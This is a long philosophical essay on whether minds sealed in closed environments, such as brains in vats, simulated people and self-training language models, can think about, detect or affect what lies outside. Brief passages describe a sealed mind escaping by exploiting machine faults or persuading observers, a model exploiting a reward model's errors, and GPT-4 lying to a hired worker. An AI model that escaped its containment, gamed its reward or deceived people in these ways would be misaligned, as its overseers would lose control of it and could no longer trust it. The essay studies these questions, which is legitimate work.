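# Whether a mind confined to a closed informational environment can transcend its limits

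## What a closed environment is, and what it would mean to get beyond its limits

A closed informational environment is a setting in which a mind receives no new information from outside after the start. The outside includes the machinery that runs the environment. Philosophers have long used imaginary settings of this kind to ask what anyone can know about the world. Computer scientists now face a practical version of the question, because they can build programs that train on their own output and want to know how much such programs can learn. Three cases come up repeatedly.

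A brain in a vat is a brain kept alive in a laboratory, with a computer wired to its nerves. The computer sends signals that the brain cannot tell from ordinary experience, so it seems to the brain that it is walking down streets and talking to people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* explains, the sceptic argues that you do not know you are not such a brain, because your experience would be exactly the same if you were.

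The inhabitant of a computer simulation need not have a brain in the outer world, because the computer can run her mind as well as her surroundings. She can drop stones, time their fall and work out laws, but a programmer chose those laws. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are in her position.

A self-training program repeatedly writes text and trains on it. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) defines such a loop as closed if it takes in no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no verdicts from a fixed checker that is independent of the program's current state. Everything the loop produces after a given round then depends only on the program's state in that round and internal randomness.

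### Bits and language models

Much of this literature uses "information" in a technical sense, measured in bits. You gain one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. Three yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining drawers will find it, so learning its location gives you 3 bits. For n equally likely possibilities, learning which is true gives you log₂ n bits. Bits measure how much uncertainty shrinks, regardless of how much the answer matters, so learning which of the eight drawers holds a lost vaccine would also give you 3 bits.

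A closed environment can contain information that no one inside has extracted. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) works through a case that applies to the drawers. A searcher who opens b of n drawers gains, on average, log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits. Opening four of eight drawers gains an average of 2 bits, because half the time the searcher finds the coin and gains 3 bits, and half the time four drawers remain and the searcher gains only 1. Opening more drawers raises the average to at most 3, though the contents of the chest never change. A sealed mind can therefore keep learning for some time from material already inside its environment, but the hard question is what happens when that material runs out.

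A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it selects a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, so it is 1 bit for a token given a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a token given 1/8. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the total penalty.

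Everything a model learns about the world in this way comes from outside text. Developers often train it further on human preferences between answers. These preferences are also outside information, as Schaul (2024) points out in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, so a loop that keeps asking people is not closed. Developers can instead train a second network to predict what people would prefer, then use its predictions in place of further human judgments. The loop is then closed, but the model may learn to exploit the second network's mistakes, with nobody there to correct them.

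### Degrees of closure

Whether a setting counts as closed depends on where one draws the boundary. If the boundary surrounds only the vat brain, signals cross it every second, but if it also takes in the computer, perhaps nothing does. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the wider kind of boundary. His closed system has no inputs or outputs, but it contains an agent that has both. An observer outside the system scores the agent's performance but cannot pass the score back in, so the agent has to learn from stand-ins for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function that the designers put in place beforehand.

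If the boundary is drawn wide, the most closed environment is one that nothing has ever entered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes a case close to this, imagined by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Brains have been in a vat for as long as they have existed. Their world contains nothing except brains, the vat and a laboratory with supercomputers, and it all arose at random. No scientist designed it, so no scientist's knowledge of trees or cities could have got into the signals the brains receive.

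A looser arrangement allows input at the start and none afterwards. The brain of an adult who was put in a vat last night still has decades of memories of real trees. A self-training program that began as an ordinary language model is in much the same position, since its parameters hold what it learned from human text. Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who debate for millennia without ever going out to observe anything. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) studies a small-scale version, in which several copies of one language model receive a body of evidence once and then read only each other's answers. It contrasts this with an open arrangement in which a checker returns to the evidence in every round.

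The simulated person receives input all her life, all of it from a constructed world. The same is true of the vat brain, if the computer's streets and conversations count as a world. How much this input tells them about the outside depends on how the world was constructed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) remarks in *The Singularity* that whoever designs a virtual world leaves some information about themselves in the design, and that inhabitants could draw inferences from it. A world built by someone is therefore a little less closed than Putnam's accidental laboratory, even if its builders never send a message.

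A system can be sealed against incoming information while someone watches it from outside. Chalmers argues that anyone who wants to use a virtual world can hardly avoid letting information out, because observing it already does so. This output matters to closure because observers may react to what they see, and their reaction can become an input. However, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers thinks it likely that most simulations in the history of the universe will run unobserved, with their makers collecting statistics at the end.

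Whether an environment is closed can also depend on how quickly the share of outside information falls. Zenil and colleagues model a program that trains in each round on a mixture of outside data and its own current output. If the outside share falls as one half, one third, one quarter and so on, both the share and the program's initial error shrink towards zero, and only a hundredth of that error is left after 99 rounds. If the share falls faster, as one quarter, one ninth, one sixteenth and so on, at least half of the initial error always remains. The model is idealised, since it leaves out the noise from training on finite samples. Still, it shows that a loop can be open even when the share of outside data eventually falls below any fixed level.

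One disagreement in this literature is mostly about words, and it causes a good deal of confusion. A chess program that learns by playing against itself generates all of its own games and receives nothing from outside. Schaul would call the whole system closed. Zenil and colleagues say the loop is not closed in the sense they care about, because the rules of chess determine who won and the program cannot change them by becoming more confident. The same is true of a program that writes mathematical proofs and submits them to a proof checker. Both descriptions can be right, because each system receives no outside information but contains a verifier, a procedure that judges outputs independently of the program in training. A self-training loop without a verifier is much more isolated than a chess program, even though neither receives any information from outside.

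### Five things that "transcending the limits" can mean

People who ask whether a sealed mind could transcend its limits may have any of five achievements in mind.

A mind might get beyond the limits of a closed environment by referring to the outside, that is, by having thoughts about things there. But if a brain has always been in a vat, it is not obvious that its word "vat" refers to the glass container in the laboratory. Semantic externalism, the view that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on the thinker's causal links to things, makes this a serious problem.

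A mind in a closed environment might discover that there is an outside. To do so, it would need evidence or an argument that ought to persuade it, not just a lucky guess.

It might infer what the outside is like: how its physics works, say, or who built the enclosure and why.

A mind in a closed environment might grow more capable than its starting materials seem to allow. Schaul imagines a closed system that contains a proof checker and a stock of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a reward for each new verified proof, accumulates useful lemmas, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The example shows what kind of achievement getting beyond the limits would be, and the agent doesn't need to know that anyone is watching.

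Finally, the mind might act on the outside by persuading an observer to do something or by exploiting a fault in the machine that runs it. This requires a channel, meaning any route by which a state on one side of the boundary affects a state on the other.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Chalmers describes virtual worlds with a simple simulated physics in which the inhabitants' minds run as separate processes. The inhabitants find no brains when they examine their bodies, and he expects them to become dualists, who believe that their minds are distinct from the physical world around them. They would be right that their thinking happens outside the physics they can study, so they would have discovered that there is an outside. But if they concluded that their thinking happens in an immaterial soul, they would be wrong about what the outside is like, since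 it happens in a computer.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Most discussion of how a mind might grow more capable has concerned superintelligence, and Chalmers supplies the usual labels. He uses AI for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is about as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The labels assume that intelligence can be compared across systems, an assumption Chalmers grants that people might question.

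The argument that machines could get from AI+ to AI++ largely by their own efforts comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage that Chalmers quotes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers adds that if humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, it can design something better than the best that humans could build, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He described the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make" because he expected such machines to design all later ones.

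The claim that a mind can get beyond the limits of a closed environment is separate from the claim that machines will get faster. In the simplest version of a speed explosion, computer designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. Once the designers are themselves computers, the next doubling takes one calendar year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point. A mind that runs a thousand times faster in a closed environment gets through the available information a thousand times sooner, but the information is the same.

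Good's reasoning has an obvious gap, because the improvements might shrink from one machine to the next until the sequence levels off. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pressed this objection, and Chalmers answered that his version of the argument defines each generation as exceeding the previous one by at least some fixed amount. That removes the formal problem but leaves open whether every generation can improve by that much, and Chalmers accepts that a critic may attack the premise there.

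Zenil and colleagues find a different gap in Good's argument. The argument needs machines that produce better machines, but a machine can select better designs only if it has feedback on which ones are better. A sealed program that generates endless candidates and also does all the judging may just become more consistent with its own judgments. Schaul is far more optimistic but asks for something similar. He argues that a closed system can master any capability if its internal feedback stays in line with what the outside observer wants, the experience it generates stays broad enough, and it has enough memory and computing power. He treats the shortage of computing power as probably temporary, but says that none of the training methods for language models at the time he wrote supplied adequate feedback. Schaul and the sceptics therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, and much of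 their disagreement is about how far designers can build a good enough judge into a system before sealing it.

The older, philosophical side of the subject goes back to René Descartes, who imagined in his *Meditations* (1641) that an evil demon deceives him about everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* presents the vat as a modern version of that demon. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that we cannot be brains in a vat, because what words refer to depends partly on contact with things. In 2010 Chalmers connected the sealed mind to Good's intelligence explosion. He proposed that people create AI in virtual worlds for safety, but warned that a superintelligence there would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, objected in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that no such intelligence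 could arise in a closed system, because intelligence depends on rich bodily interaction with the world. Chalmers replied that designers could simulate the body and its surroundings too.

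## Whether a sealed mind can think about the outside

A mind in a closed environment has to be able to think about the outside before it can find out anything about the outside. Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* that a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat cannot think about vats, trees, or the laboratory around it, even if its experiences are exactly like ours.

Putnam's argument begins with an ant that crawls over sand and happens to leave a track that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and the likeness is an accident. In a similar example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who has never heard of Genghis Khan sneezes and happens to produce the sound "Genghis Khan", but has not mentioned anyone. Putnam thinks mental images work the same way. Suppose there are no trees on Mars, and a Martian sees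 a splash of paint that happens to look like one. He may form an image that exactly matches your image of a tree, but in Putnam's view it is not an image of a tree, because nothing connects the Martian with trees.

The ant, the sneezer and the Martian all lack a causal connection. Putnam holds that a word refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal link. This condition leaves open which links are appropriate, but they can be long. Nobody alive has met Genghis Khan, yet our use of his name goes back through a chain of speakers to people who did.

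Putnam had already argued that the contents of a speaker's head do not settle what her words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes a thought experiment in which Oscar lives on Earth and his psychological twin Toscar lives on Twin Earth. The planets are identical except that in place of water, Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Neither man knows the chemistry, yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and Toscar's refers to XYZ. This is the standard case for semantic externalism. The causal condition is weaker, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy even some opponents of externalism, such as John Searle, appear to accept it.

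### What a vat brain's words refer to

Putnam applies the condition to brains that have spent their whole lives in vats, in a laboratory that exists by accident. He leaves out the mad scientist of the usual story so that the brains have nobody to borrow words from. If they could borrow words from a scientist, much as we borrow "Genghis Khan" from earlier speakers, their word "tree" might refer to real trees.

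The brain's word "tree" must therefore refer to something else, if it refers at all. Putnam suggested three candidates: the tree-like images in the brain's experience, the electrical impulses that produce those images, and the features of the computer program that produce the impulses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the features of the program, because they are related to the brain's word as trees are to ours. The same feature is responsible every time the brain seems to see a tree. So when the brain says "Here is a tree" while that feature is active, what it says is true. On this account, most of the vat brain's everyday beliefs are true beliefs about the program.

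When the brain says "I am a brain in a vat", it says something false. Its words "brain" and "vat" also refer to features of the program, so the sentence would be true only if the speaker were one feature of the program inside another. But the speaker is a lump of tissue in a tank, and a visitor to the laboratory could point at it and truly say "That is a brain in a vat." Putnam compared the brain's sentence to "All general statements are false", which is itself a general statement, so if it were true, it would be false.

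The result depends on what the brain's words refer to. If its sentences are about electrical states, then "I am a brain in a vat" is true whenever a certain electrical state occurs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this state might well occur.

### Brueckner's reconstruction

The philosopher Anthony Brueckner turned Putnam's reasoning into an explicit argument. In what follows, "brain in a vat" always means Putnam's lifelong kind, and Vat-English is the language such a brain speaks. "Brain\*" stands for the feature of the program that makes a vat brain seem to see brains, and "vat\*" for the feature that makes it seem to see vats. The argument is in the first person because each of us has to go through it for ourselves. With slightly simplified wording, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs as follows:

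1. Either I am a brain in a vat and speak Vat-English, or I am not and speak English.
2. If I speak Vat-English, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true only if I am a brain\* in a vat\*.
3. No brain in a vat is a brain\* in a vat\*, because a brain is not a feature of a program.
4. So if I am a brain in a vat, my sentence is false.
5. If I speak English, my sentence is true only if I am a brain in a vat.
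6. So if I am not a brain in a vat, my sentence is false.
7. So my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false in either case.
8. So my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true.
9. My sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am not a brain in a vat.
10. So I am not a brain in a vat.

Step 9 relies on my already knowing what my own words mean. By step 8 I have learned only that a certain sentence is true in whichever language I speak. Suppose a trustworthy friend tells you that a Danish sentence is true. If you know no Danish, you know that the sentence is true without knowing what it means. I am in a similar position after step 8. If I speak Vat-English, the sentence is true because I am not a brain\* in a vat\*, which can be the case even if I am a brain in a vat. To use step 9 I seem to need to know that I speak English, and hence that I am not in a vat, which is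 what the argument was supposed to prove. Brueckner raised this objection himself in 1986.

Defenders of Putnam reply that you can say when your own sentences are true without knowing which language you speak. You can say that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and a vat brain could truly say the same in its language. This suggests a shorter argument. My word "tree" refers to trees, if it refers to anything. A lifelong vat brain's word "tree" does not refer to trees. So I am not a lifelong vat brain. Brueckner came to defend an argument of this kind.

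Gary Ebbs, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on the subject, thinks that Putnam's argument still fails for anyone who starts from no beliefs about the world. If I may infer that my word "tree" refers to trees whatever my situation, then I should accept that it does so even if I am a brain in a vat. That contradicts the claim that a vat brain's word "tree" does not refer to trees. Ebbs thinks the argument works only for someone who begins with her ordinary beliefs about brains, computers and language, and then finds that the vat hypothesis does not fit with them. Putnam described his reasoning as neither empirical nor a priori. On this reading the argument is respectable, but it will hardly persuade a sceptic who refuses to grant those ordinary beliefs.

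The limit on a sealed mind comes from step 2, so it does not depend on whether the proof succeeds. If the causal condition is right, a lifelong vat brain has no word for vats, even if none of us can prove that we are not such brains. The vat brain can even go through the short argument without error and correctly conclude that it is not a brain\* in a vat\*, but this does not help it learn where it is.

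### Brains that keep their words

Suppose that surgeons moved your brain into a vat last night. Your word "tree" would still refer to trees, because you spent years in contact with them and with people who talk about them. You could therefore think "I am a brain in a vat" and be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that Putnam's argument cannot rule out this case, but adds that the case is less threatening than that of a brain that has always been in a vat, since you would still know where you were born and that you own a black cat. The philosopher David Christensen thinks it is an equally strong reason for doubt.

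It is unclear how long the old meanings would last. If the brain went on talking about simulated trees for fifty years, an externalist might expect its word "tree" to gradually come to refer to something in the program that simulates them. The words of a self-training program that began with human text might shift in the same way, if they refer to anything at all.

At the opposite extreme, a computer might produce the brain's experiences at random, without the regularity in the machinery that Putnam's vat brain needs to have a language. No stable feature of the program would cause the experiences that seem to be of trees, so the brain's word "tree" would refer to nothing. An externalist would say that the brain's sentences express no thoughts, so the brain could not even be mistaken about the outside.

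### Nagel's reply

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accepted, for the sake of argument, that a brain in a vat cannot think that it is in a vat, and concluded that this made scepticism worse. He argued that we should then worry that we lack the concepts to think the truth about ourselves, and that our circumstances prevent us from ever acquiring them.

Ebbs argues that an externalist cannot make sense of this worry. When we learn Danish or Chinese we may gain new concepts, but Danish and Chinese speakers live among the same kinds of things as we do, so their concepts give us no reason to doubt everything we think. For there to be thoughts as foreign to us as ours are to a brain in a vat, there would have to be speakers who applied words to things that nobody could describe in terms of anything in space and time. Ebbs thinks an externalist cannot understand what those speakers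 would be doing.

A vat brain could give this answer too, and it would be wrong. All the speakers it knows of share its surroundings, so it could dismiss the idea of thoughts beyond its reach. Ebbs could reply that we understand the vat brain's predicament only because we can describe its laboratory, and that nobody has described ours. That is true, but Nagel worried that we might be unable to describe it.

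Joshua Thorpe and Crispin Wright (2022) state Nagel's worry without words like "vat". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they need only logical concepts, the concept of a thinker, some concepts about how words come to refer, and the idea that something matters. In the predicament they describe, some facts would matter enormously to us if we knew them, but our situation prevents us from referring to the things those facts involve. A brain that had always been in a vat could correctly think this about itself.

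### Reference by description

A mind can also use a description to pick out a particular thing that it has no name for. Detectives who have never met a murderer can talk about "whoever killed the victim". A vat brain might similarly think about "whatever causes my experiences". The computer fits that description, and the brain does not need to have seen it.

Putnam's condition allows this, since it requires a speaker to have causal interaction with the kind of thing in question "or with things in terms of which they can be described." The vat brain also has causal contact with the computer, which produces all its experiences, but that contact is the wrong sort to make the brain's words "vat" or "computer" refer to the machinery.

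However, the description picks out the computer only if its words mean the same inside the vat as outside. "Experience" seems to, because the brain really has experiences, but "cause" is less clear. If the brain learned the word by watching simulated billiard balls, a strict externalist might say that it refers to a relation within the program, which we can call cause\*. Perhaps nothing outside the program stands in that relation to the brain's experiences.

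I think this objection fails for most simulations, because the relation within the program is causation. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) points out, in reply to a different objection, that the parts of a working computer really affect one another. When the feature for one billiard ball changes the feature for another, this is real causation, so the brain has encountered plenty of it. A brain that watched a fixed recording would encounter less, since one recorded ball does not move the next.

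By the same test, other words keep their meaning for a sealed mind if its environment contains real instances of what they refer to, or if they don't need instances to have meaning.

- It keeps "three", because three simulated stones involve three of something, and it keeps "not", "all" and "if", which do not depend on contact with any particular kind of object.
- It keeps "computation". A simulated pocket calculator that adds two numbers really adds them, since what makes a process an addition is the pattern it follows and not the material that follows it.
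- It loses "tree", "water", "brain" and "vat", if Putnam is right that the simulated versions are not the real things.
- "Time" and "distance" are doubtful. The computer's states really do follow one another, so the brain has met a real before and after. Two simulated towns that seem a mile apart may correspond to circuits at any distance from each other, or to the same circuit at different moments.

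A lifelong vat brain can therefore think that a computation that is not part of the world it perceives causes all its experiences. Every word in that thought keeps its ordinary meaning, and the thought is true. The brain can also ask whether there are one or more such computations, and whether something else caused them. It cannot think that the computer stands in a room or that there are trees outside. The semantic limit mostly affects thoughts about kinds of things, so a sealed mind can still think about the outside's structure.

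### Chalmers on digital objects

Putnam's argument assumes that trees are not features of a program, but his own view of how words refer makes this harder to take for granted. He held that cats could turn out to be robots, in which case "cat" would refer to robots and there would still be cats. By the same reasoning, perhaps trees could turn out to be features of a program. Brueckner replied that this possibility does not help the sceptic, because if trees are features of a program, then a brain that lives among such features can be right about trees.

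This possibility is central to Chalmers's view, which he first set out in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). In *Structuralism as a response to skepticism* (2018), he bases it on the claim that physical things are whatever plays a certain structural role. A table holds up plates, stops your hand and takes a push to move. In a simulation, a digital object does the same with digital plates and hands, so it is a table. Someone in the simulation who believes there is a table in front of her is right, although she may not know it is made of bits. Chalmers holds that most beliefs are true in a perfect simulation, which reproduces a whole universe in great detail.

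Putnam wanted to show that we are not brains in vats, whereas Chalmers thinks we cannot rule out the simulation hypothesis. Chalmers regards it as roughly equivalent to two claims that people already take seriously: that someone created the world, and that computation underlies physics. Both claims could be true without making ordinary beliefs false, such as your belief about where you left your keys.

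Having true everyday beliefs does little to help a sealed mind think about the outside. On Chalmers's account, the beliefs of people in a simulation are mainly about the inner world, so a true belief about a digital table gives them no information about the machine running the simulation. They still need structural and causal descriptions to think about that machine.

Chalmers's critics doubt that his defence works even for the inner world. Richard Hanley (2016) argues from the meaning of kind terms (words for kinds of things) that Chalmers's view may be attractive but does not defeat the sceptic. Grace Helton, in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, raises the problem of other minds. Even if something that plays the role of a table is a table, something that behaves like your sister may have no mind. She suggests that knowledge that depends on other minds may need a separate defence. Chalmers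 answers that convincing human behaviour may be impossible without consciousness, and that if it is possible, it casts more doubt on other minds than on the physical world. This reply defends beliefs about physical objects, but many of the beliefs people care about most are about other people.

Another doubt is about how much of the world a simulation contains. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines one that contains only one city. All news from elsewhere is fake, and anyone who crosses the city limits vanishes and later reappears with false memories of a trip. Chalmers replies that detailed memories of San Francisco require a detailed model of San Francisco, and a long video call with a friend in California requires something close to a simulation of the friend, so small simulations tend to grow into large ones. He still allows at least a one-in-ten chance that, if we live in a simulation,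 it is a small one in which much of what we care about does not exist.

### Schneider's illusory worlds

In *Illusory world skepticism*, the philosopher Susan Schneider accepts that simulated objects are real but denies that this answers the sceptic. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora who builds a simulation to deceive the people in it. Pandora gives their world laws quite unlike those of her own, invents a history and a religion for them, and adds AIs that spread falsehoods on their internet. Everything in the simulation is real in the sense that it consists of something, but Schneider still calls the world an illusion because Pandora designed it to mislead.

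She argues that the chance of our being in an illusory world may not reach ten per cent but is not negligible. If the simulation argument, a statistical case that we probably live in a simulation, is right, she expects the builder to be a superintelligent AI, and she cites cases in which AI systems have deceived people. GPT-4, for instance, told a worker it had hired online that it was a person with a visual impairment. But a lie to get past an online test for robots is weak evidence about whether the builder of a universe would want to mislead its inhabitants about physics.

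Chalmers replies that Pandora may intend to deceive and still fail. If she thinks she has tricked people into believing in tables, she has made a philosophical mistake, because they have tables. The invented laws are the laws of the simulated world. People there are ignorant of the laws of Pandora's world, but they have a false belief only if they think their own laws hold there too. Chalmers grants that a simulation could contain much local misinformation, as ordinary life does, but says he has no clear picture of how anyone could deceive people about everything at once.

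I find this reply convincing about tables but less so about history. If Pandora started her world last Tuesday with forged archives and implanted memories, its historians are wrong about nearly every event they have studied. Chalmers could answer, as he did to Schwitzgebel, that a forgery this detailed would require simulating the events themselves, but Pandora could settle for sparser records. He could also call the deception local, but it would still cover the whole past.

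The logical words that a sealed mind keeps also allow it to be wrong about the outside. Suppose a physicist in Pandora's world says that everything obeys her equations, and she means "everything" without restriction. Her claim then covers Pandora's own world, and it is false. Chalmers does not think that such beliefs are central to life in a simulation, and he is probably right for most people, though cosmologists and theologians would have more reason to worry.

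### What the limit means for knowledge and action

Having words for the outside does not give a mind knowledge of it. The brain that went into a vat last night can think "I am a brain in a vat", but it has no more reason to believe this than you do. A mind without the words may still be able to gather evidence about the outside. A lifelong vat brain that suspected a computation behind its experiences could look for signs of one without any word for the tank or the room.

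A sealed mind with a channel to the outside can affect things there even if none of its words refer to them. Suppose the computer running the brain's simulated world has a fault that makes it overheat whenever the brain tries to perform a certain dance. The brain will then warm the laboratory without having any concept of the laboratory. If the fault also makes the brain's sky flicker, the brain can learn to produce the flicker on purpose and start to think about "whatever makes the sky do that".

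A technician who noticed the heat might then type a message to the brain. The brain could borrow the word "vat" from her, just as it could have borrowed words from the scientist whom Putnam left out of his story.

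## Whether inhabitants of a simulation could find out

A person in a simulation can correctly think that a computation outside her world causes her experiences, but it is harder to say what could give her a reason to believe it. If the simulation is good enough, she will see exactly what she would have seen in a world with no computer behind it.

### When no observation helps

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible course of experience. No experiment can then favour either of them. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, you multiply the odds you gave a hypothesis beforehand by the ratio of how probable the observation was if the hypothesis is true to how probable it was if the rival is true. Suppose an inhabitant starts with odds of 1 to 99 that she is in a simulation. If the two hypotheses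 are observationally equivalent, the ratio is always 1, and her odds stay at 1 to 99 however many experiments she runs. Her final odds therefore depend only on the prior probability of each hypothesis, meaning how plausible she found it before she looked.

Unlike a perfect simulation, an imperfect one may contain errors that an ordinary world would not. If an inhabitant initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she is in a simulation, and then sees something twenty times as probable inside one as outside, that chance rises to about 17 per cent.

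However, the inhabitants would never notice many errors. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that a computer could copy a brain perfectly, and asks how closely it would have to match the timing of neurons. Chalmers replies that the match need not be exact, because brains are noisy and any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did. A simulation therefore only has to keep its timing errors within that noise. If all its errors are too small for the inhabitants to measure, they cannot tell it from a perfect simulation.

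The simulators could also hide a visible error after it happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that they could edit the memory of anyone who noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

The creators of a simulation might want its inhabitants to know about it. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) mentions a suggestion by the physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee that a creator could leave a message in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the universe. A long, readable message there would be good evidence that somebody made the universe, but its readers would have to trust the sender about whether the universe runs on a computer.

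The inhabitants could discover that they live in a simulation if it has faults or its makers tell them, but no observation could rule out a perfect simulation.

### Bostrom's argument

If observation cannot settle whether people live in a simulation, estimating how many minds are simulated might help. Bostrom considers ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation simulates people like its ancestors in enough detail for them to be conscious. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. A civilisation that ran any such simulations might therefore run a great many.

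Let f be the fraction of civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number that each of these runs. Bostrom compares everything with one real history, so a simulation with half as many people as a real history counts as half. If a real history contains H people, then for every H real people there are on average f·N·H simulated ones. H cancels, and the simulated fraction of all these people is

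f·N / (f·N + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred runs ancestor simulations (f = 0.01) and each of these runs a thousand (N = 1,000), then f·N is 10 and the simulated fraction is 10/11, or about 0.91. The fraction would fall below one per cent only if fewer than about one civilisation in 99,000 ran any simulations, or fewer than about one in 99 million if N were a million.

Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of those that survive choose to run them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

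To get from the third alternative to a claim about yourself, you need a further principle. Bostrom asks you to imagine that some percentage of people have a certain sequence in the inactive part of their genome, and that it has no effect you could notice. If you know the percentage and nothing else relevant, it should also be your degree of confidence that you have the sequence. In the same way, if 91 per cent of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, you should be 91 per cent confident that you do. The observational equivalence that made experiments useless also makes this step plausible, since you have no evidence that sets you apart from the other people in the count.

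The argument does not show that we probably live in a simulation, because nobody knows f or N. Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. If you think f·N is either 10 or zero, with equal probability, your confidence that you live in a simulation should be half of 0.91, or about 45 per cent. If you think zero is much more likely, your confidence should be much lower.

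Chalmers concludes that either we are probably simulated or there is a "sim blocker", something that prevents most people like us from being simulated. Godfrey-Smith proposes two. One is that consciousness may depend on biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in living neurons, that a computer can only represent. The other is that there may be no reason to run so many simulations. Chalmers replies that scientists would want to run them for much the same reasons they run simulations today. He also thinks a simulated brain could reproduce the patterns of activity that matter for consciousness, because causation inside a computer is real. He adds that even a doubter should give each blocker a 10 per cent chance of being absent. If the two are independent, that leaves a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. This figure is only illustrative, because Chalmers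 chose both 10 per cent estimates himself, but he thinks a 1 per cent chance is enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

### Evidence from inside

Bostrom's estimate of what computers can do comes from our physics and engineering. But if we live in a simulation, we learned both inside it, and perhaps computers outside it are nothing like ours. The argument then seems to undermine the estimate it relies on.

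Godfrey-Smith argues that anyone who seriously suspects she is in a simulation should also suspect that her memories and background knowledge are worthless. He compares her to a Boltzmann brain, a short-lived brain that some physical theories predict would form by chance in an infinite space. Someone who concludes from physics that she is a Boltzmann brain has to give up the physics, because she never made the observations that seemed to support it. Chalmers agrees about Boltzmann brains but not about simulations. He holds that simulated objects are real, so the inhabitants' perceptions and scientific theories are mostly right and they need not discard their evidence.

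This reply protects their beliefs about computers in their own world, but Bostrom needs a premise about civilisations outside the simulation.

A better reply treats the argument as conditional. If we are not in a simulation, our physics describes the real world, and what we know about computers is a fair guide to what real civilisations can build. If that knowledge suggests that simulated people vastly outnumber real ones, we cannot remain confident that we are among the real ones. If we are in a simulation, our evidence about computers may well be misleading, but the simulation hypothesis is true anyway. So although this reply doesn't give us a reliable value for f or N, it shows that the unreliability of simulated evidence is no reason to be sure that we aren't simulated.

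The astrophysicist Franco Vazza disputes the premise about computing power. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he uses the links between information and energy to calculate what it would take to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, or a coarse version of the Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He finds that none of the three is feasible in a universe with physics like ours. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* responds that this misses Bostrom's basic premise, which is that an ancestor simulation has to give its inhabitants the right experiences and can leave out most of the physics that would produce them in a real world. The program might generate a plausible reading for a neutrino detector when somebody looks at it, without having simulated a neutrino's path through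 space. Vazza's calculation is a serious problem for the claim that people in a universe like ours could simulate all of its physics. It has little bearing on simulators whose universe has other laws, though Bostrom's count doesn't cover them either, since he reasons from what our own descendants might do.

### Looking for a lattice

Beane and colleagues asked what we should see if our simulators worked roughly as physicists do now. Their model was lattice QCD, a method for computing the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and neutrons together. Physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and calculate the fields at each point. Over twelve years, one programme used grids with spacings between 0.18 and 0.045 femtometres, in boxes a few femtometres wide. A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton. The computation needed grows roughly as the fifth power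 of the size of the box divided by the sixth power of the spacing, so halving the spacing takes about 64 times as much computation. If computing power keeps growing, physicists could eventually simulate boxes the size of a cell or a person.

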